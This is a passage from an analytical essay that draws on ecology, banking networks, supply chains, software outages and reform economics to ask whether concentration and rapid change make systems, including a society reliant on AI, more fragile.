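Other recent work also finds that the steadiness of the dominant species is important. In *Functional traits mediate the effect of land use*, a study of plants and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) in grasslands and forests, the factors that most often influenced stability directly were synchrony and the variability of the dominant species. But according to *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities*, dominant species weakly stabilised plant communities at wetter sites and tended to destabilise them at arid ones. A 2008 review of evenness by Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues had likewise found no single effect, because the result depends on the traits of the species that dominate. They added that a region can keep its variety even though each place has little, if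 different species dominate in different places, but loses it when the same species dominates everywhere.

### Losing the dominant

Year-to-year steadiness is a poor guide to what happens if the dominant species fails altogether. If the steady dominant in the formula had a 1 per cent chance each year of dying out from a new disease, the total would fall to 30 per cent of normal about once a century. Ten equal species with the same independent risk would almost never lose more than half of the total at once. But a record of eleven or twelve years, typical of the plant datasets, would have an 89 per cent chance of containing no collapse of the dominant species. A study that pools 79 datasets would probably include a few collapses, but they would hardly change an average over thousands of plots that had none.

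Ohlert and colleagues tested the effect of losing a dominant species by removing it from plots in two New Mexico grasslands about a kilometre apart. Blue grama provides over 80 per cent of plant production in one grassland, and black grama does in the other. Every year from the mid-1990s, researchers cut the dominant grass down to the soil in five plots at each site and left five other plots alone. Their measurements run to 2021.

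Other species became more numerous and more varied once the dominant grasses were gone, so those grasses had been suppressing variety. But the more varied plots produced less. The remaining species took 16 years to make up the whole loss in the blue grama grassland, and they never fully made it up in the black grama grassland. Most of the recovery came from other grasses, which fill much the same ecological role as the missing one.

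This supports the first premise but also limits it. The dominant species had displaced others, and its loss left a gap that lasted for many years. But the displaced species had not disappeared from the area, and at one site they eventually filled the gap. Recovery can be much quicker. Ohlert and colleagues cite a South African savanna where other plants replaced the lost production within a year after drought killed back the dominant grasses, and an alpine tundra where replacement took two years after researchers removed the dominant plants. Even among plant communities, the time needed to replace the main component ranges from one year to more than two decades.

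The experiment can't show whether these grasslands would have been better off without a dominant grass from the start. To find out, researchers would have to expose dominated and mixed plots to the same shock. The grass also didn't disappear all at once, because some of it grew back before each year's cutting.

### Newcomers and predators

The dominant species discussed so far have mostly lived alongside their neighbours for a very long time. The argument about AI concerns something closer to a powerful newcomer. The best-known example is the Nile perch, a large predatory fish that people released into Lake Victoria in East Africa in the 1950s and early 1960s. Its numbers stayed low for about two decades and then rose sharply. Roughly 200 of the lake's native species of cichlid, a family of small fish, disappeared or nearly did.

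Farm run-off and sewage also contributed to the loss of native species by making the water murkier and poorer in oxygen, and fishing had already reduced some of them. Meanwhile the total catch rose several-fold, and the perch became a major export. The change could look like a success when measured in tonnes of fish, even though it was a catastrophe for the number of species. The larger catch depended on far fewer species than before, so it was more exposed to anything that harmed the perch.

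The 2023 IPBES assessment of invasive species, a worldwide intergovernmental review, found that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions of plants and animals and were the only driver in 16 per cent. It also reported that people have established more than 37,000 species outside their native range, of which about 3,500 are known to be harmful. The rest, roughly nine in ten, have no known serious effect, although many of them have never been properly studied. The Nile perch shows that an introduced species can also seem harmless at first and do damage later.

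Communities in which species have unequal shares may be easier to invade. De Roy (2013) introduced a foreign strain into bacterial communities similar to those of Wittebolle and colleagues, at 0.1 or 1 per cent of the cells. Where no salt was added, the strain spread further in communities with more unequal shares. It reduced the communities' ability to break down nitrogen compounds by about the same amount whether shares were equal or not. However, Ohlert and colleagues cite studies of some plant communities in which dominant species help to keep invaders out. A dominant species presumably blocks newcomers that need the same resources and leaves openings for those that do not.

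A powerful species can also protect variety. In the 1960s the American ecologist Robert Paine kept a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State clear of a predatory starfish species. The number of species he tracked there fell from 15 to 8, he reported in 1966. The starfish had been eating mussels, the strongest competitors for space on the rock. Without the starfish, the mussels spread and crowded out most of their neighbours.

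The starfish had great power over one species, which would otherwise have become dominant, but the starfish itself never held most of the space or living matter. Grazing animals had a different effect in the plots that Valencia and colleagues studied. Fencing them out made plant communities steadier, and heavier grazing made the plants rise and fall together more. Whether a powerful species preserves variety therefore depends on what it eats. The starfish preserved variety by eating the species that would have dominated, whereas the Nile perch reduced it by eating hundreds of species that already shared the lake.

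### From ecosystems to societies

The variance formula applies to any system, so it works for tax returns as well as tonnes of grass. Variety doesn't protect a society from a shock that affects every component equally, just as it didn't protect the bacteria from cold. Ecology also suggests that the number of components is a weaker guide to resilience than how the largest ones react to each kind of shock and how quickly the smaller ones could grow to replace them.

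The finding that dominant species are often steady is harder to apply to a new technology. The dominant plants in long-term plots have survived past droughts, frosts and diseases at those sites, while natural selection and local history have removed many plants that could not. A new technology has not been through such selection, so the results for blue grama or prairie grass are weak evidence that it will be steady. This doesn't mean it will do harm as the Nile perch did, since most introduced species do no known harm, but people must judge its steadiness from tests and short records.

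Replacement may also be harder in a society than in a grassland. When researchers cut the blue grama, they left soil and sunlight that other grasses could already use, so those grasses needed only time to grow. If an AI system did work that nobody had ever learned, people would also have to train before they could take it over.

Unlike other species, however, people can plan. A rare grass survives beside a dominant one only if it happens to find enough space, but people can keep an expensive backup for a shock they have never seen, as the tax office does when it pays clerks to practise. They can also break up a dominant company before it fails. A dominated society could therefore be safer than a dominated meadow, provided that people act on what they foresee. But people can also cause shocks deliberately. Unlike salt, which doesn't target the least tolerant strain, an attacker looks for the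 flaw in the system on which everyone depends.

Ecosystems also have no goal, so researchers have to choose what to measure. Wittebolle and colleagues measured nitrite, and Isbell and colleagues measured plant growth. The same communities might have looked more or less resilient if they had measured something else. In a society, people have their own goals and disagree about them. A country in which one AI system kept food, power and hospitals running through every crisis would count as resilient by most ecological measures, even if its citizens had lost self-government.

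## Does concentration make economies and infrastructure fragile?

Banks, factories and computer networks fail more often than dominant species do, and people keep better records of the consequences. These records do not show that concentrated systems fail more often than others. The danger is clearer when many users depend on the same thing, which can happen even in a market with hundreds of competing firms.

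### Banks that became alike

Robert May, who had shown that complexity can destabilise an ecosystem, later studied banks with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Haldane and May explain in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that the banks that became alike by diversifying before the crisis of 2007–2008 shared risk models, held similar assets and borrowed in the same markets.

Their simplest illustration has N banks and N kinds of asset that rise and fall independently. Each asset has a small chance ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, a given bank fails with probability ε, and all of them fail with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead holds an equal slice of every asset, the banks are identical and can only fail together. The probability of this is

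Nᴺεᴺ / N!.

If five banks each have an independent one in 100 chance of failing, spreading the risk cuts each bank's chance to about one in 380 million but makes the collapse of all five 26 times as likely. Haldane and May conclude that the system becomes riskier when banks become more alike, even though each bank becomes safer. On these figures, though, becoming alike would still reduce the expected harm unless losing all five banks did about 20 million times as much harm as losing one.

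Banks that hold the same mix of assets do so well here because a mixed bank can almost always absorb the fall of a single asset. Larger falls change the result. Suppose two banks can lend to farms, to factories or to both, and each fails if it loses more than a tenth of its assets. Farm loans and factory loans each have an independent 1 per cent chance of crashing in any year.

| How the banks lend | Value lost in a crash | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
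|---|---|---|---|
| One to farms, one to factories | 16% or 30% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both to farms and factories equally | 16% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Both to farms and factories equally | 30% | 2% | 2% |

The danger of banks holding the same mix of assets depends on how large a shock is compared with what each bank can absorb. If two banks each split their assets evenly between farms and factories, a 16 per cent crash in one sector costs each bank 8 per cent of its assets, and both survive. A 30 per cent crash costs each bank 15 per cent, so a crash in either sector ruins both.

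### When links stop absorbing losses

Loans between banks have a similar turning point, which Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) located in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. In their model, each bank owes money to other banks and to senior creditors, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. In a normal year, every bank has a little left over. A bank that suffers a loss uses up this surplus and passes the rest of the loss on to the banks that lent to it, which do the same. A bank's depositors lose money only if it can pay the other banks nothing.

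Suppose ten banks each have 1 unit to spare in a normal year and owe one another much larger sums. They could form a ring, in which each bank has borrowed from only one other. They could be fully linked, so that each has borrowed equally from all nine others. Or they could form two separate groups of five, with full links inside each group. The table shows how many banks fail after a loss at one of them.

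| Loss at one bank | Ring | Fully linked | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A loss of 7.5 uses up the first bank's spare unit and leaves 6.5 for its creditors. In the ring, one creditor bears all of it, fails and passes on 5.5. Seven banks fail in all before the loss runs out. In the fully linked system, each of the nine creditors loses 0.72 and survives.

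A loss of 12 exceeds the ten spare units in the whole system. In the fully linked system, each creditor now loses about 1.2 and fails. It then pays the other banks less than it owes them, which adds to their losses, and all ten fail. With two separate groups, five banks survive because they had lent nothing to the banks in trouble.

In general, if a bank has a normal income of a and owes v to its senior creditors, the turning point for n banks is a loss of

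n(a − v),

which is all the spare money in the system. Below it, the fully linked network is the most stable. Above it, full linking is as bad as the ring, and weakly linked groups do better. Haldane had suggested in 2009 that highly connected financial systems would be "robust-yet-fragile" in this way. A supervisor who had only seen losses below 10 would have good reason to prefer the fully linked system, and nothing in the record would warn of what a loss of 12 could do.

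Separation also has disadvantages. A loss of 7.5 units causes five banks to fail in the divided system but only one in the linked system. After a loss of 12 units, the first bank's depositors lose 2 units in the linked system and 7 in the divided one, where fewer banks share the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a network mainly by how many banks fail, but a government that had to compensate the depositors might give more weight to their losses.

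The turning point comes at a smaller loss when several banks are hit at once or when one bank makes up much of the system. If p banks suffer a loss at the same time, each has to lose only n(a − v)/p to bring down the fully linked system. If five of the ten banks had made the same bad investment, a loss of 2 at each would be enough. To see the effect of size, suppose that each bank's spare money is 5 per cent of its normal income. With ten equal banks, one of them would have to lose half its income to use up the whole system's spare money, while a bank that made up half the system would have to lose only 10 per cent.

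The model leaves out panic and forced sales. Haldane and May point out that a loss on a loan shrinks as creditors share it, but forced sales lower prices for every bank that holds the same asset, and this effect grows with each failure. Real banks may therefore reach the turning point sooner than the formula predicts. Haldane and May recommend dividing the financial system into modules and making the largest and best-connected banks hold more capital. But they also see advantages in central clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of every trade in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price). A clearing house replaces many links with one hub that everyone relies on, so they say it must be extremely robust.

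### Countries with a few large banks

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, found that countries with a few large banks had fewer banking crises, which is evidence against the idea that concentration by itself makes banking fragile. Like the earlier article *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), their study covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, and it counts 47 crises. They measured concentration by the share of assets held by a country's three largest banks, which averaged 72 per cent. A share 21 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a yearly chance of a crisis about one percentage point below the average of 4 per cent. Over 18 years, that would reduce the chance of at least one crisis from 52 to 42 per cent.

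A lack of competition does not seem to explain why concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, because countries that made it easier to open and run a bank also had fewer. The link between concentration and stability also disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for average bank size and limits on lending abroad. They suggest that large banks may have spread their loans more widely, though they call this evidence exploratory.

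Haldane and May feared that wider spreading would make banks alike, and the study's data end ten years before the crisis that prompted their warning. The study also records only whether a crisis happened, so a rescue that cost a country 2 per cent of its yearly output counts the same as one that cost 20 per cent. Fewer crises could therefore still have done more damage.

Economic theory suggests that concentration could make banks either safer or riskier. On an older view, banks with few rivals earn high profits, which cushion them against losses and give them more to lose from recklessness. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) describes an opposite effect, which works through borrowers. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose a safe project that returns 112 or a gamble that returns 118 half the time and otherwise nothing. If the gamble fails,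 the firm goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 5 per cent interest, the safe project earns the firm 7 and the gamble 6.5 on average. If a bank with few rivals charges 10 per cent, the safe project earns only 2 and the gamble 4, so the firm gambles and the bank's loans become riskier. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò later tested the theory and found no evidence that countries must choose between bank competition and stability.

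Later reviews found that bank competition had almost no effect on financial stability on average. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies, and *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) added 762 from 35 others. The average correlation across all 1,360 estimates was between −0.001 and −0.009, on a scale where 0.07 counts as small.

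An average near zero could mean that competition makes little difference, or that it helps in some settings and does harm in others. Havránek and Žigraiová found that results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability. The most common measure of stability in the studies they reviewed was the Z-score, which tracks the risk that a single bank will fail. Haldane and May's identical banks would score very well on that measure until they all collapsed together. The reviews are therefore good evidence that competition doesn't make the typical bank much safer or riskier, but weak evidence about how it affects the risk of joint collapse.

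### Large firms and their suppliers

The banking model has a turning point because banks can default. A bank passes on its losses once it runs out of money, but it does not pass on its windfalls. Ordinary production can work differently. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if good and bad surprises pass from firm to firm in proportion, the size of fluctuations in total output depends on how unequal the firms' positions in the network are, not on the number of links.

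Economists used to assume that swings in individual firms' output cancel out across a whole economy. When the swings are independent, total output has a standard deviation of s√H, as with the grocers. In an economy of a million equal firms, H is one in a million, so if each firm's output typically swings by 12 per cent a year, the total swings by only 0.012 per cent. But a single firm with 5 per cent of the country's output would move the total by 0.6 per cent, fifty times as much as all the equal firms together.

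Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that unequal firm sizes matter for the stability of real economies. As the number of firms, N, grows, swings in total output shrink in proportion to 1/√N if the firms are equal in size, but much more slowly, in proportion to 1/ln N, if their sizes are as unequal as those in the United States. Going from 10,000 firms to a million would reduce the swings by 90% with equal firms, but by only a third with US-like firm sizes.

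Gabaix then took the 100 largest American firms and calculated how far each one's productivity growth differed from the group's average. He weighted these differences by the firms' sales and found that they explained about a third of the variation in the growth of national output. Subtracting the average removes shocks that hit all the large firms alike, but it may leave some that several firms shared. The result concerns ordinary fluctuations, which Holling would treat as a matter of stability. A large firm can also raise a country's growth. In 2000 the phone maker Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth.

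A firm's sales can understate its importance if others cannot do without what it makes. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) traces the effects of the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of the country's output. But firms elsewhere that bought from the disaster area grew about 3 to 4 percentage points more slowly over the following year than comparable firms that did not. The damage also reached firms that sold to the area and firms with no direct links to it. The paper estimates that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points that year.

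How much harm the loss of a supplier does depends on whether its customers can find a substitute. The German company Merck had the only plant in the world making a certain glittering pigment for car paint, near Fukushima. When it shut after the 2011 earthquake, Ford and Chrysler stopped taking orders for cars in some colours, but buyers could choose another colour. The earthquake also damaged a factory belonging to the chipmaker Renesas, which disrupted car production for months because a car can't run without microcontrollers. Nobody could have told from either company's share of the economy which loss would be serious.

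### Shared seed and shared software

In 1970, many companies sold many different maize hybrids in the United States, but about 85 per cent of the crop shared one type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Breeders liked this type because plants that carried it produced no pollen, so seed companies did not have to remove the tassels by hand to make hybrid seed. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. The concentration index H may have been low when measured across seed companies, but it was above 0.7 when measured across types of cytoplasm.

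Recovery took about a year. Average yields fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970, then rose to 88 in 1971. Drier weather helped, and seed companies still had maize with normal cytoplasm and knew how to remove tassels by hand. The old method cost more, but it gave farmers a backup.

Software can spread a shared weakness much faster. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of rules for detecting attacks. According to the company's analysis, a new rule used 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. The program then read memory it should not have, and because it runs deep inside Windows, it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

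Those machines were less than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers running other operating systems kept working, an example of response diversity. Most American airlines returned to normal within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest company that rents out computing power, had a different kind of failure on 20 October 2025. For reliability, it ran three independent copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. According to Amazon, engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database and could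 not cope with the backlog, so problems lasted for most of the day. Running three copies protected against a broken machine, but all three followed the same rules, and the fault lay in how they interacted.

A month later Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, also had an outage. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that its machines use to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare distributed the larger file across its whole network within minutes, and the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded the size limit.

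In all three outages, a company made a mistake while trying to keep its service secure or reliable, without any attacker involved, and automation spread the mistake to every customer before people could react. CrowdStrike's customers had bought its product for protection, and sending a rule file to every machine within minutes is usually an advantage, because new attacks also spread quickly.

### What a dominant supplier is worth

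People choose dominant suppliers for good reasons. A pharmacy could not afford a round-the-clock security team, but a supplier with thousands of customers can divide the cost among them. Large suppliers can also repair a known flaw for everyone at once, buy equipment more cheaply and hire engineers who have seen the same fault many times. To judge these suppliers fairly, one has to compare their failures with those their customers would have had on their own.

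Suppose a city has 100 pharmacies. If each runs its own computers, failures close each one for 20 hours a year, at random times. If they all use one large supplier, failures close each one for only 5 hours a year, but all at the same time. The shared supplier reduces the total time lost from 2,000 pharmacy-hours a year to 500. But patients can no longer walk to another pharmacy when theirs is closed, so for those 5 hours nobody in the city can collect a prescription.

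If the harm grows with the square of the number of pharmacies closed at once, the shared supplier does about twenty times as much harm as the separate computers, despite being four times as reliable. If the harm grows only in proportion to the number closed, the shared supplier does a quarter as much harm as the separate computers. In this example, the two arrangements do equal harm when harm grows with the number closed raised to the power of about 1.3. Nobody can work out that power by counting failures, because it depends on what customers can do while the pharmacies are closed.

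Using different suppliers protects a system whose firms can replace one another, but it can add downtime when the firms all depend on one another. Suppose ten firms in a chain must all be working for any of them to produce. If each has its own computers, which fail at random for 20 hours a year, the chain stops for nearly 200 hours a year. If they share a computing supplier that is no more reliable, their outages coincide and the chain stops for only 20 hours.

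The available counts are also biased, in both directions. An outage at AWS makes headlines around the world, while hardly anyone records the failures of clinics' own servers, so the public record makes large suppliers look worse than they are. But a short record can leave out the worst failures, as it can for a dominant species. If the pharmacies' supplier also had a 1 per cent chance each year of an outage lasting a month, its average would rise from 5 hours a year to about 12. That is still less than 20, but the whole city could now be without a pharmacy for a month.

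People can sometimes keep a dominant supplier and still limit how many customers fail together. Before its outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent rule files to everyone at once. Afterwards, it decided to stage the rule files too. If the faulty file had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines, it would have crashed about 85,000, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release.

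This works only when a fault appears before the next stage begins. Growers adopted the vulnerable maize over more than a decade, and it did well until a strain of the fungus appeared that could exploit its weakness. Breeders in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that maize with this cytoplasm was unusually prone to the disease. American seed companies had years to act on that warning but kept planting more of this maize.

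## Does fast change do damage that slow change does not?

American growers took more than a decade to adopt the vulnerable maize, but the slow adoption did not save their crop in 1970. Speed clearly matters in other cases, such as diving. A diver who comes up from deep water in stages usually surfaces in good health, while one who comes straight up at speed may be crippled by nitrogen bubbles in the blood, although both end at the same pressure. The case for introducing AI gradually needs this kind of evidence, from fast and slow changes that end in the same place, because if both do equal damage, slowing down only postpones the harm.

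### When a system cannot keep up

A system can leave its usual state because conditions change until that state no longer exists, as if Holling's bowl had flattened out. A random shock can also throw the ball over the rim. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) described another way, called rate-induced tipping, in which a stable state exists at every moment but moves too fast for the system to follow.

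Let x be the state of a system and L a condition around it, such as temperature. Their simplest model is

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m,

where m is a positive constant. If L stays fixed, the system rests at x = −L − √m, the bottom of the bowl. The rim is at x = −L + √m. The system returns to the bottom after any push that leaves it short of the rim, and runs away after a larger one. A higher L moves the whole bowl sideways without changing its shape, so no fixed value of L is dangerous.

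Suppose L rises steadily at speed v. The bowl moves at the same speed, and the ball lags behind, partway up the side. Relative to the bowl, the ball can roll back towards the bottom at a speed of at most m, which it reaches halfway between the bottom and the rim. If v is less than m, the ball settles at a fixed distance behind the bottom and keeps up for as long as L rises. If v is greater than m, the bowl moves faster than the ball can roll, and the rim eventually passes beneath the ball.

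Fast change also reduces resilience before anything visibly goes wrong. At a speed of 0.9, a sudden push of 0.63 is enough to tip the system, compared with 2 when L is not changing. A system that a recent shock has pushed towards the rim also tips at a lower speed. If it starts four-fifths of the way from the bottom to the rim, it tips at any speed above 0.64.

In this model L keeps rising, but most real changes eventually stop. If the system starts at rest and the rise stops before the rim passes beneath the ball, the ball rolls back to the bottom. The largest rise the system can recover from therefore depends on how fast L rises.

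| Speed of the rise (m = 1) | Largest total rise the system survives |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Any |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| Instant | 2.0 |

A rise of less than 2 is harmless at any speed, so speed matters only when the total change is large. In a society, m would correspond to the fastest pace at which institutions can adapt, which is the subject of premise 2 and which nobody has measured.

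Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, looked for the same effect in models of ten real networks of plants and pollinators, from South Africa to Greenland. They raised the rate at which pollinators die off steadily from a lower to a higher value. For each speed, they followed 100,000 different starting states, all of which would have led to survival if the death rate had stayed at the lower value. If T is the time the rise takes, their results fit the formula

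chance of collapse = B e^(−CT).

B is the chance of collapse if the change is instant, and it ranged from 7 to 88 per cent across the networks. C measures how quickly that chance falls as the change is spread over more time. In the Argentine network with the highest B, C is 0.12. The chance of collapse there is 69 per cent if the change is spread over 2 units of time, 27 per cent over 10, 8 per cent over 20 and 0.7 per cent over 40. One unit is the time in which a small plant population without competitors or pollinators would grow by about 35 per cent.

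Panahi and colleagues warn that slowing down may not work unless the rate of change is practically zero, because the risk climbs steeply once the rate leaves zero. But their formula also supports a more hopeful reading. In the Argentine network, spreading the change over one more unit of time removes about 11 per cent of the remaining risk, and a rate that looks close to zero on their graph may be a change spread over a few dozen units. They also drew their starting states from the whole possible range, including many close to collapse, and a network that starts near its usual state would collapse less often.

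Both studies use models to show what could happen. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* describes measuring how sensitive real ecosystems are to the speed of change as perhaps one of the biggest challenges ahead. Experiments on small organisms are easier because researchers can run the same change at several speeds.

### The same dose at different speeds

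Haley Lindsey and colleagues exposed 1,255 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, one group received the highest dose after its first transfer to fresh liquid, a second halfway through the experiment, and a third only at the end. Jenna Gallie, a member of the team, reported that fewer populations survived when the dose rose faster.

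One reason is that a slow rise leaves more bacteria alive, which gives more chances for a useful mutation. The team also found a second reason, described in the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013). Some mutations protected the bacteria only at low doses but prepared the way for further mutations that worked at high ones. Bacteria exposed to the full dose at once could not take this two-step route and had to rely on single mutations. The survival figures alone would be weaker evidence, because the gradual group spent much less time at the highest dose. The genetic work strengthens the case because the researchers tested each mutation separately and found the intermediate steps.

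Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tracked more than 2,000 populations of baker's yeast under rising salt, according to McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011). Populations were more likely to adapt when the salt rose slowly and they had modest contact with other populations. They were also much more likely to survive a rapid, severe rise if they had exchanged members with a population that had already been exposed to the salt. Staged release similarly works only if what the early group learns reaches the others in time.

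Speed can also affect whole communities. In *Abrupt rise in atmospheric CO2 overestimates community response* (2005), Klironomos, Allen and colleagues studied soil fungi that live in partnership with plant roots. Over six years, they raised carbon dioxide either in one jump or gradually over 21 generations. The jump immediately reduced the number of fungal species and changed how the partnership worked. After the gradual rise, the fungi did not differ significantly from those in ordinary air. The gradual group spent less time at high carbon dioxide levels, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, because the decline followed the jump so quickly. Klironomos and colleagues cautioned against applying the result to more complex plant communities, according to Iowa State University's *Adaptation of Plant Systems to CO2 Increase*.

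A similar experiment with warming gave a different answer. In *Final thermal conditions override the effects of temperature history and dispersal* (2014), Limberger, Low-Décarie and Fussmann put ten species of algae into flasks and warmed some of the flasks by 5 degrees Celsius, either in one step or by 0.2 degrees a day. They placed the sudden step in the middle of the gradual rise, so that both groups had the same average temperature. Slower warming did not significantly reduce the loss of species. The final temperature mattered much more. Two of the species could not grow at all in the warmest conditions when tested alone, and slower warming does not help a species that cannot adapt to the final temperature.

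Other experiments suggest that slowness matters mainly when a sudden change would kill the population before it could adapt. Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017) raised antibiotic doses for *E. coli* by 25, 50 or 100 per cent a day in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*. Lines of bacteria died out when the dose exceeded what even the fastest-adapting lines could tolerate, but the key resistance mutations appeared at every speed. In Wageningen University's *Gradual changes in the environment delay evolutionary adaptations*, yeast grew for about 500 generations with toxic metals at levels that were either high from the start or rose gradually. Both groups ended up equally fit, and the gradual rise only delayed adaptation.

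Slow change can even leave a population worse prepared than sudden change does. In *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018) put some populations of small worms straight into very salty conditions and raised the salt gradually for others over 35 generations. The worms relied on genetic types already present, because the experiment was too short for new mutations to help much. Sudden salt quickly favoured the types best suited to it. Under the gradual rise, natural selection first favoured types that did well in mild salt but worse in strong salt. The best types for strong salt became rare, and some populations lost them by chance. The researchers kept each population at about 10,000 breeding worms, which largely removed the danger of extinction that makes sudden change so harmful to bacteria.

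Both the bacteria and the worms adapted during the change. Adapting to the intermediate doses helped the bacteria tolerate the final one, but the worms that did best in mild conditions were poorly suited to the final conditions.

### Reform in one leap or in steps

A government that reforms an economy must keep enough political support to finish its reforms. When communist rule ended in eastern Europe, economists disagreed about whether to free prices, sell state firms and open markets all at once, in a "big bang", or in stages. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a country where nobody knows how well the reforms will work or who will gain from them. In the model, a gradual package may be easier to start, and the best order of reforms creates supporters for the later steps.

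Gradual reform is also easier to reverse if it fails. Suppose a reform has a 60 per cent chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If it fails, the government will reverse it, which loses 60 if the whole reform is in place but 10 if only the first step is. Carrying out the whole reform at once is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60, or 36 on average. Suppose that going in stages reduces the value of the benefits by 20 because they arrive later, but that the first step reveals whether the rest will work. Gradual reform is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 10, or 44 on average. If delay reduced the value of the benefits by more than about 33, carrying out the whole reform at once would be better.

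The gradual route also loses its advantage if the government learns nothing from the first step. It would then discover a failure only after completing the reform, and going in stages would be worth just 24. This can happen because some reforms work only together. Freeing prices may achieve little while a single state firm still supplies the whole market, so a half-reform can fail even if the complete reform would have succeeded.

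Advocates of rapid reform also fear that opponents will regroup if the government moves slowly. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that both sides want reforms to last. A big bang makes it hard for the next government to go back, while gradual reformers try to win new supporters at every stage. Being able to reverse a reform is therefore valuable when the reform turns out to be a mistake, but it is dangerous when the reform threatens only a powerful minority, who could use the chance to undo it. A tax office that keeps its clerks while it tries out an AI system can return to the old system if the new one fails, but people who profited from the old system could also use that option to bring it back.

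The experience of countries that moved from central planning towards markets doesn't clearly show whether fast change does more damage than slow change. Poland freed most prices in January 1990, went through a sharp recession and was growing again by 1992. Russia freed most of its prices two years later, but its output kept falling for most of the decade. China let markets develop alongside its planned economy over many years, and its economy grew quickly throughout. These countries also differed in many ways besides speed, including their institutions, debts and industries. Speed also varied between reforms within the same country. Poland freed prices quickly but sold many of its large state firms slowly, whereas Russia privatised quickly.

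*Gradualism versus Big Bang* used earlier estimates from these countries to simulate growth under each approach. Even a fairly small chance that a government would reverse the reforms made gradualism the better choice. The estimates behind the simulation imply that new reforms reduce growth at first and raise it later, so a country that reverses them loses growth early on without getting the later benefit. But the simulation can't show what would have happened if Poland had gone slowly or Russia had been able to carry out its reforms better.

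### Workers who cannot wait

Automation can raise a country's income in the long run and still come too fast for the people it displaces. *Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi, models displaced workers who take time to move into new work and can borrow only a limited amount. Suppose a clerk loses a job that paid 30,000 a year and needs two years of training for one that pays 40,000. She could live almost normally while she trained if she could borrow against her future pay, but otherwise she may have to sell her home or skip meals during those two years.

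When firms decide how fast to automate, they compare the cost of a machine today with its savings over many years, using market rates of interest. They don't take into account that automation lowers displaced workers' income in the early years, when those workers can't borrow and need money most. The workers would give up a good deal of later income to have more in that period. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too much, and that a government would want to slow them down for the sake of efficiency, even if it did not care about inequality. In their model, the government taxes automation only until the displaced generation has found new work or retired, which takes about 40 years.

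An alternative to slowing automation is to lend money to displaced workers or support them directly, which would deal with the cause. But in a working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing automation brought important gains even alongside generous social insurance. They estimated that the best policy would raise overall welfare by 4 per cent. The gains in their model would be smaller if displaced workers could retrain faster than it assumes.

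Fast change can also do more damage when training places are limited. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares economies that adopt AI at different speeds but end up with the same level of automation. Faster adoption displaces no more people in total, but when it displaces them faster than the system can retrain them, some give up on work for good. Suppose 1,000 clerks lose their jobs and colleges can retrain 100 a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody has to wait long. If they all come within two years, 800 clerks are still waiting after those two years, and the last of them waits another eight. Colleges could prevent the queue by offering 500 places a year, so the damage depends on how quickly they can expand.

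### When slow change is worse

Postponing trouble can make it worse, as fire control in the western United States shows. In the region's dry pine forests, frequent small fires used to burn off dead wood and young trees without killing most of the old ones. For much of the twentieth century, the Forest Service tried to put out every fire quickly. Fuel built up, and some of the fires that firefighters failed to stop became hot enough to kill the old trees too.

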